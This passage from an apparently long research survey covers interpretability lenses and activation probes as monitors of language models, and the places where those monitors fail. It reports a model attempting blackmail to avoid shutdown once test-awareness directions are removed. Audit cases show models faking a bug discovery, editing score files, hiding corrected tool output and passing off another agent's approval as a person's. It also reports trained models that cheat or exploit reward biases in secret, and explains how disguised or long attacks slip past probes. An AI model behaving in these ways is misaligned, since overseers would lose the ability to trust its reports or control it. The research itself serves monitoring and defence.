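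Larger dictionaries were also not always more reliable in this study. He and colleagues replaced the unembedding's rows with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how often the result agreed with the model's top token. For Gemma-4-E2B, doubling both the number of features and the number active per token lowered agreement from 62% to 33%, even though it raised the share of variance explained in the rows from 71% to 83%. The same change improved agreement in the other seven models they tested.

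### Does the Jacobian lens work on other models?

Most of the original evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from Claude, so its reliability depends partly on whether others can reproduce the results on other models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The lens seemed to work well when fitted on only 10 prompts of 128 tokens, but he expects it to miss some concepts and give many false positives.

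Nanda also doubts that every detail holds across models. In Claude's middle layers, swapping an intermediate concept such as France changed the final answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself, which is evidence that the model reasons in steps. On some of his Qwen prompts, the two swaps worked about equally well.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, covered four smaller models and reproduced five of six main findings. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens at predicting the model's output from the middle layers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens did better, agreeing with the model's top token 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

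The selectivity finding did not replicate in the smaller models. When they had to continue a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made them switch to French, which Claude had not done. In another test, replacing France with China left answers about Germany unchanged in Qwen2.5-7B, but Gemma-2-9b gave Beijing as Germany's capital with a probability of 0.72. Both models have a width of 3,584, so width does not explain this difference.

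The Jacobian lens failed most clearly on GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, compared it with the logit lens on the two smallest versions of the model. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the smallest version and in 22 of the 23 tested in the second smallest.

The choice of test may partly explain this result. The Jacobian lens also predicts the next token less well than the logit lens in most of Claude's layers, and the post did not test whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts. The logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, too. The post's other test is harder to dismiss because it scored the lenses on tokens up to five places ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage. In the smallest GPT-2, the Jacobian lens's loss was 8 to 9 nats higher than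 the logit lens's. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the Jacobian lens probably did worse than guessing. This suggests distorted scores more than a lack of information.

Too little fitting text probably doesn't explain the Jacobian lens's poor results. The post used 30 sequences, and results hardly changed with 150, while Nanda needed only 10 prompts on a much larger model. The choice of positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408. The first token's activation is often very large, so it may have distorted the average. Even after this correction, the Jacobian lens still performed worse in every layer.

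Model size could explain why the Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens in Qwen's 1.5B version but better in the 7B version, since *JLence* used the same code for both. In the larger GPT-2, the Jacobian lens also trailed by less on later tokens, by about 5 to 7 nats instead of 8 to 9, although it still did worse on the next token in nearly every layer. Size alone does not explain why the test with Germany worked in a model with 7 billion parameters but failed in one with 9 billion from a different family.

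## Does low effective dimensionality cap what a monitor can detect?

Low effective dimensionality does not by itself limit what a monitor can detect. A signal that makes up 0.05% of the variance in a set of activations can still separate two classes with 97.7% accuracy. A monitor's limits come mostly from its vocabulary, the supply of labels, the number of concerns it has to cover and the number of false alarms people will accept.

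### The argument for a cap

The argument has four steps:

1. A readout that depends on k fixed directions cannot respond to changes at right angles to all of them.
2. Activations with a low effective dimensionality vary meaningfully along only a few directions.
3. A monitor can therefore use only those few directions, however many it reads.
4. A few directions can distinguish only a few conditions, so many kinds of misbehaviour must go undetected.

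A monitor that reads fixed directions does miss some changes in the activation. If a k × d matrix R maps an activation h to the reading Rh, adding any vector v with Rv = 0 to h leaves the reading unchanged. These vectors fill at least d − k dimensions, usually a large share of the space. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that compresses each 5,120-dimensional activation into 64 learned features. The activation at any one token can therefore vary in at least 5,056 dimensions without affecting those features.

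The probe still caught 93.1% of harmful passages in its main test. A monitor misses a kind of misbehaviour completely only if the misbehaviour changes nothing that the monitor reads, and many properties affect many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used iterative nullspace projection and found 20 linear directions that encode deception in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. A probe that reads only one of these directions can still detect deception.

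Even if the activations lie exactly within r dimensions, a monitor may be able to detect more than r properties. A yes-or-no property needs only one direction, and superposition allows more sparse features than dimensions. However, at most r linear readings can be uncorrelated, so with seven dimensions, an eighth probe would have to overlap with at least one of the other seven.

### A strong signal in a weak direction

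The argument also assumes that directions with little variance carry little information. Effective dimensionality measures how much activations vary, but detection depends on how far apart two classes are relative to the variation within each class.

Suppose half of a set of activations come from honest answers and half from deceptive ones. Both classes are Gaussian with the same spread, and they differ along two directions:

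| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within each class | 100 | 0.01 |
| Gap between the class averages | 2 | 0.4 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.2 | 4 |
| Accuracy of a probe on this direction alone | 54% | 97.7% |
| Share of total variance | 99.95% | 0.05% |

The best threshold is halfway between the two averages. A probe's accuracy is then Φ(gap / (2 × standard deviation)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

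The participation ratio of these activations is 1.001 and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues is 1.004, so the data is almost one-dimensional by both measures. The top principal component points almost exactly along direction 1, so keeping only that component would lose nearly all of the signal and reduce accuracy from 97.7% to 54%.

For any number of directions, the separation D between the classes is given by

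D² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. The accuracy of the best linear probe is Φ(D/2). Along the principal directions of Σ, the formula becomes

D² = δ₁²/λ₁ + δ₂²/λ₂ + …,

where δᵢ is the gap along direction i and λᵢ is the variance within each class. The variance is in the denominator, so a small gap can be very useful if the variance is smaller still. In the example, direction 1 contributes 0.04 to D² and direction 2 contributes 16.

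Detection can therefore be excellent even when the effective rank is low. A high effective rank also doesn't guarantee good detection, as the near-zero signal for unexpected errors in Llama-3.1-8B showed.

### What it costs to read a weak direction

Weak directions are easily lost in noise. If rounding, interference between features or some other source adds noise with variance N in every direction, each λᵢ in the formula becomes λᵢ + N. In the example, noise with a variance of 0.01 lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 92%, and noise with a variance of 1 lowers it to 59%. A probe on direction 1 alone would stay at 54% in both cases, because that direction's variance is already large.

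Finding a weak direction also takes labels. The best probe in the example gives direction 2 a weight 2,000 times as large as direction 1's, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. In a real model, the probe must also learn to ignore thousands of other directions. If it already has the correct covariance and learns only the class averages, from n labelled activations split equally between the classes, its accuracy is about

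Φ(D² / (2√(D² + 4d/n))).

For a width of 4,096, this gives 65% with 40 labels, 86% with 400 and 96% with 4,000. A real probe would probably need more labels, because it also has to estimate the covariance.

Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving with more labels at about a million labelled passages, with no clear plateau. They also trained matching probes with either one label per passage or one per conversation. The probes trained on passage labels scored about 0.90 at finding harmful requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.60–0.65 for those trained on conversation labels. The probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm.

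### Directions that barely affect the output

Evidence from image classifiers contradicts a similar argument for a cap, based on influence rather than variance. The argument is that a monitor loses little by ignoring directions that barely affect the model's output.

In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) tried to detect images unlike those in a classifier's training data. Their main model, ResNet-50, turns a final activation with 2,048 coordinates into scores for 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the scores. They used the singular values of the final weight matrix to split each activation into a decisive part, which largely determines the scores, and an insignificant part, which barely affects them. They set the boundary so that the two parts had about the same average length.

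They then measured how closely each part of a new image's activation matched the same part for training images. The table gives the detection scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Part compared | Images very unlike the training data | Images similar to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.878 | 0.718 |
| Decisive part | 0.763 | 0.702 |
| Insignificant part | 0.927 | 0.675 |

The insignificant part was the best at detecting very unusual images and the worst at detecting subtly unusual ones. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pushes every activation towards the directions of the known classes, even when the image belongs to none of them, but leaves the other directions mostly unchanged, so they keep more information about what makes an image unusual. Their full method combined the comparison of insignificant parts with a measure of the decisive part based on class scores.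 It scored 0.970 on very unusual images, better than either measure alone. On subtly unusual images it scored 0.842, slightly below the 0.849 for the decisive part's measure alone.

This advantage does not hold for every network. In MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, the insignificant part scored 0.964 on texture images but only 0.65–0.73 on three other datasets.

Directions with little influence also differ from directions with little variance. When the team used the lowest-variance directions instead of the least influential ones, the score for very unusual images fell to 0.716. One direction with no effect on the class probabilities lined up most closely with the highest-variance principal component.

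Language models have comparable directions. The "dark" components that the unembedding barely registers helped Kuleshova and colleagues flag unsupported answers, as described earlier.

### Limits that are real

Some tools cannot show certain things, no matter how much information the activation contains. The Jacobian lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a plan whose main idea has no one-token name might not appear clearly. The lens also shows only about six unrelated words from a list at once, so a relevant concept could be missing because others displaced it.

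Monitoring for many concerns at once creates a different limit, because false alarms add up. Suppose twenty probes each flag 1% of harmless conversations and their errors are independent. Together they flag 18% of harmless conversations. To bring the total down to 1%, each probe can flag only 0.05%. A probe with D = 4, as in the worked example, catches 95% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate but only 76% at 0.05%.

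A single broad probe would avoid this problem, but it may detect each concern less well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes for deception. The best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the average detection score by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, because it relies on choosing the probes after seeing the results. But in experiments on synthetic data, probes matched to a known kind of deception also often beat the baseline.

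Linear monitors also fail when two classes have the same average activation. Then δ is zero, so D is zero in every direction, and reading more directions linearly does not help. The arithmetic model described earlier uses information in a form that linear tools mostly miss.

### What the Jacobian lens misses

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests which abilities depend on the concepts that the J-lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, across a band of layers. They left in place the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to produce next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its immediate output. They then tested the altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with an unaltered smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

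Five tasks were almost unaffected, even when the ablation covered the widest range of layers:

- answering multiple-choice questions
- finding the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Performance fell well below Haiku's on seven other tasks: two-step questions, analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. The remaining two tasks used the same maths problems, with and without written working. The model did much better when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results in J-space.

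A J-lens monitor should therefore be most useful for misbehaviour that requires several silent steps. It might miss misbehaviour that needs only recognition or copying, such as extracting a password from a file.

The division between the two groups of tasks is imperfect. Trivia and multiple-choice questions both draw on stored facts, yet the ablation greatly affected only trivia. The ablation also removed at most ten J-lens vectors, while about 25 are typically active at once, so the tasks it did not greatly affect might still depend on some of the others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the ablation by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

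In another experiment, the J-lens did not show a quantity that the model was using. Claude continued passages with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters in a line. It broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and the model answered 46. Swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke lines. What a monitor can read may therefore depend on what the model is asked to do.

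The opposite error is also possible, because a word can appear in the readout without affecting the task. In the earlier experiment with Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether Claude was naming the language or just continuing the text, even though continuing the text did not depend on it.

### Test awareness and blackmail

Before a model has written anything, the J-lens can also show considerations that affect its behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The readout included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown announcement. But the readout had already included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario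 as artificial.

To find out whether this recognition affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal:

| | Unaltered | Test-awareness directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model said the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
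| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Test awareness therefore seems to have been one reason for the model's good behaviour. It was not the only one, because the model still refused to commit blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. Removing 28 directions at every position might have disrupted its reasoning in other ways.

The result matters for monitoring because a few word directions, which accounted for a small share of the variance, carried information that affected a serious decision. A safety test that measured only behaviour would have recorded zero blackmail attempts in 180 runs, but would not have shown that this was partly because the model recognised the test.

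### Readouts from safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audits of its models. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored these results in its reply and made up research progress instead. The readout at a position inside the results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently interpreted them as an attempt to manipulate it.

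Four cases came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

- After failing to find a bug in an operating system kernel, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before any word about deception in its own text.
- Asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file. The readout included "manipulation" as it typed the false values.
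- It replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without disclosing this. "Secret" appeared immediately after the wrong output.
- It had another agent approve its action, then treated the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

These cases show what the lens can reveal, but not how often it would raise a false alarm. For example, "fake" could also appear when a programmer asks for fake data to test a website.

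Two experiments with deliberately misaligned models come closer to a controlled test. In one, the model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "secretly" and "trick" often appeared in its readout at the start of a response, but almost never in a comparison model's readout. The words did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding, so a monitor that checked only ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

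The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score responses during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" These words never appeared in the comparison model's readout, and the logit lens did not show them in the misaligned model. In both experiments, the researchers already knew what the models had learned when they chose which words to count, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown aim would not have.

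Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour that training has reinforced often enough could become automatic and bypass J-space, as line breaking does. They do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through J-space, and they recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several.

### Misuse probes at Google DeepMind

Probes for one kind of misuse have been tested on far more data than the J-lens has. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

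They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds, including long prompts and disguised attacks. The long prompts, many with more than 900,000 tokens, each contained a harmful request hidden in a large amount of ordinary code. The disguised attacks were harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

| Monitor | Benign coding prompts flagged | Benign long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
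|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

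The two linear probes both read one direction per token and use the same training method, but one missed 99.1% of long attacks and the other missed 1.7%. They differ only in how they combine token scores, so the number of directions did not cause the high miss rate.

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. Suppose 300 harmful tokens score 5 each in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and all the others score −1. The average is −0.998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest moving average keeps the signal, but a long prompt also gives harmless text more chances to produce a high score. The probe that used this method flagged 13.6% of benign long prompts and 75% of benign multi-turn conversations about security.

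As a compromise, the rolling attention probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The windows come from earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues on detecting high-stakes conversations. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also reduced missed long attacks, to 1.3%, but was 22 times as expensive.

Disguised attacks remained difficult for most of these monitors to detect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also report wide error bars, so small differences between the better probes may not be meaningful.

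### Combining probes with larger classifiers

Probes are useful despite these errors because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so running them takes almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

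A developer can therefore run a probe on everything and send only uncertain cases to a classifier that uses more compute. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that combining linear probes with separate classifiers improves detection. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that start with a probe.

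### A probe with memory

Alfano and colleagues built their probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score can reflect earlier parts of a conversation. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text.

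The memory appears to have mattered more than the number of features. A probe without memory used twice as many features per token, 128, but detected only 83.3%. Its detection score across low false-positive rates was also lower, at 0.835 compared with 0.884.

At the same threshold, the probe's false-positive rate varied greatly with the source of the text. The probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from the team's own simulations, 6.9% of those from real use, and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The Gray Swan figure is uncertain because the sample was small. On a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%.

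Even that rate can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught 94% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.56% of the rest would raise about 60 false alarms for every harmful session it caught.

The probe's advantage was less clear on isolated requests, which differ from the long conversations it was trained on. It caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. The language-model classifiers did better when few false alarms were acceptable. Another test replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. With the probe added, the share of all attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers got no feedback from the probe, so this does not show how well it would resist attacks designed to fool it.

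### Deception probes

A monitor can have a high average detection score and still miss many cases at low false-positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on transcripts of AI agents working under pressure. Its probe for falsification had a detection score of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. But it caught only 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

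If the scores for honest and deceptive text followed Gaussian distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean catching about 79% of deceptive text at a 2% false-positive rate and 71% at 1%. The actual detection rates were much lower, which suggests that a few neutral turns scored very high and forced the threshold up. A combined probe for falsification, concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at a 2% false-positive rate.

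These probes read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts, not from the Gemini agent that wrote them. The test therefore measures how well activations help to recognise deception in a transcript. It does not show whether a probe could detect a deceptive intention that leaves no trace in the text.

Changing the prompt may improve detection more than changing the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance was explained by the design of the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The training data, the choice of layer and the method of combining tokens each explained far less. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses a related method, prompted probing, which trains a probe on the model's activations when it is given a prompt written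 for the task. Such prompts could make a property easier to read, just as asking for a line's length brought numbers into the J-lens readout.

It is still unclear how well probes would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade them, and Alfano and colleagues leave this question open. Readouts can change even when a model's outputs stay the same, so a monitor may become inaccurate while the model behaves normally.
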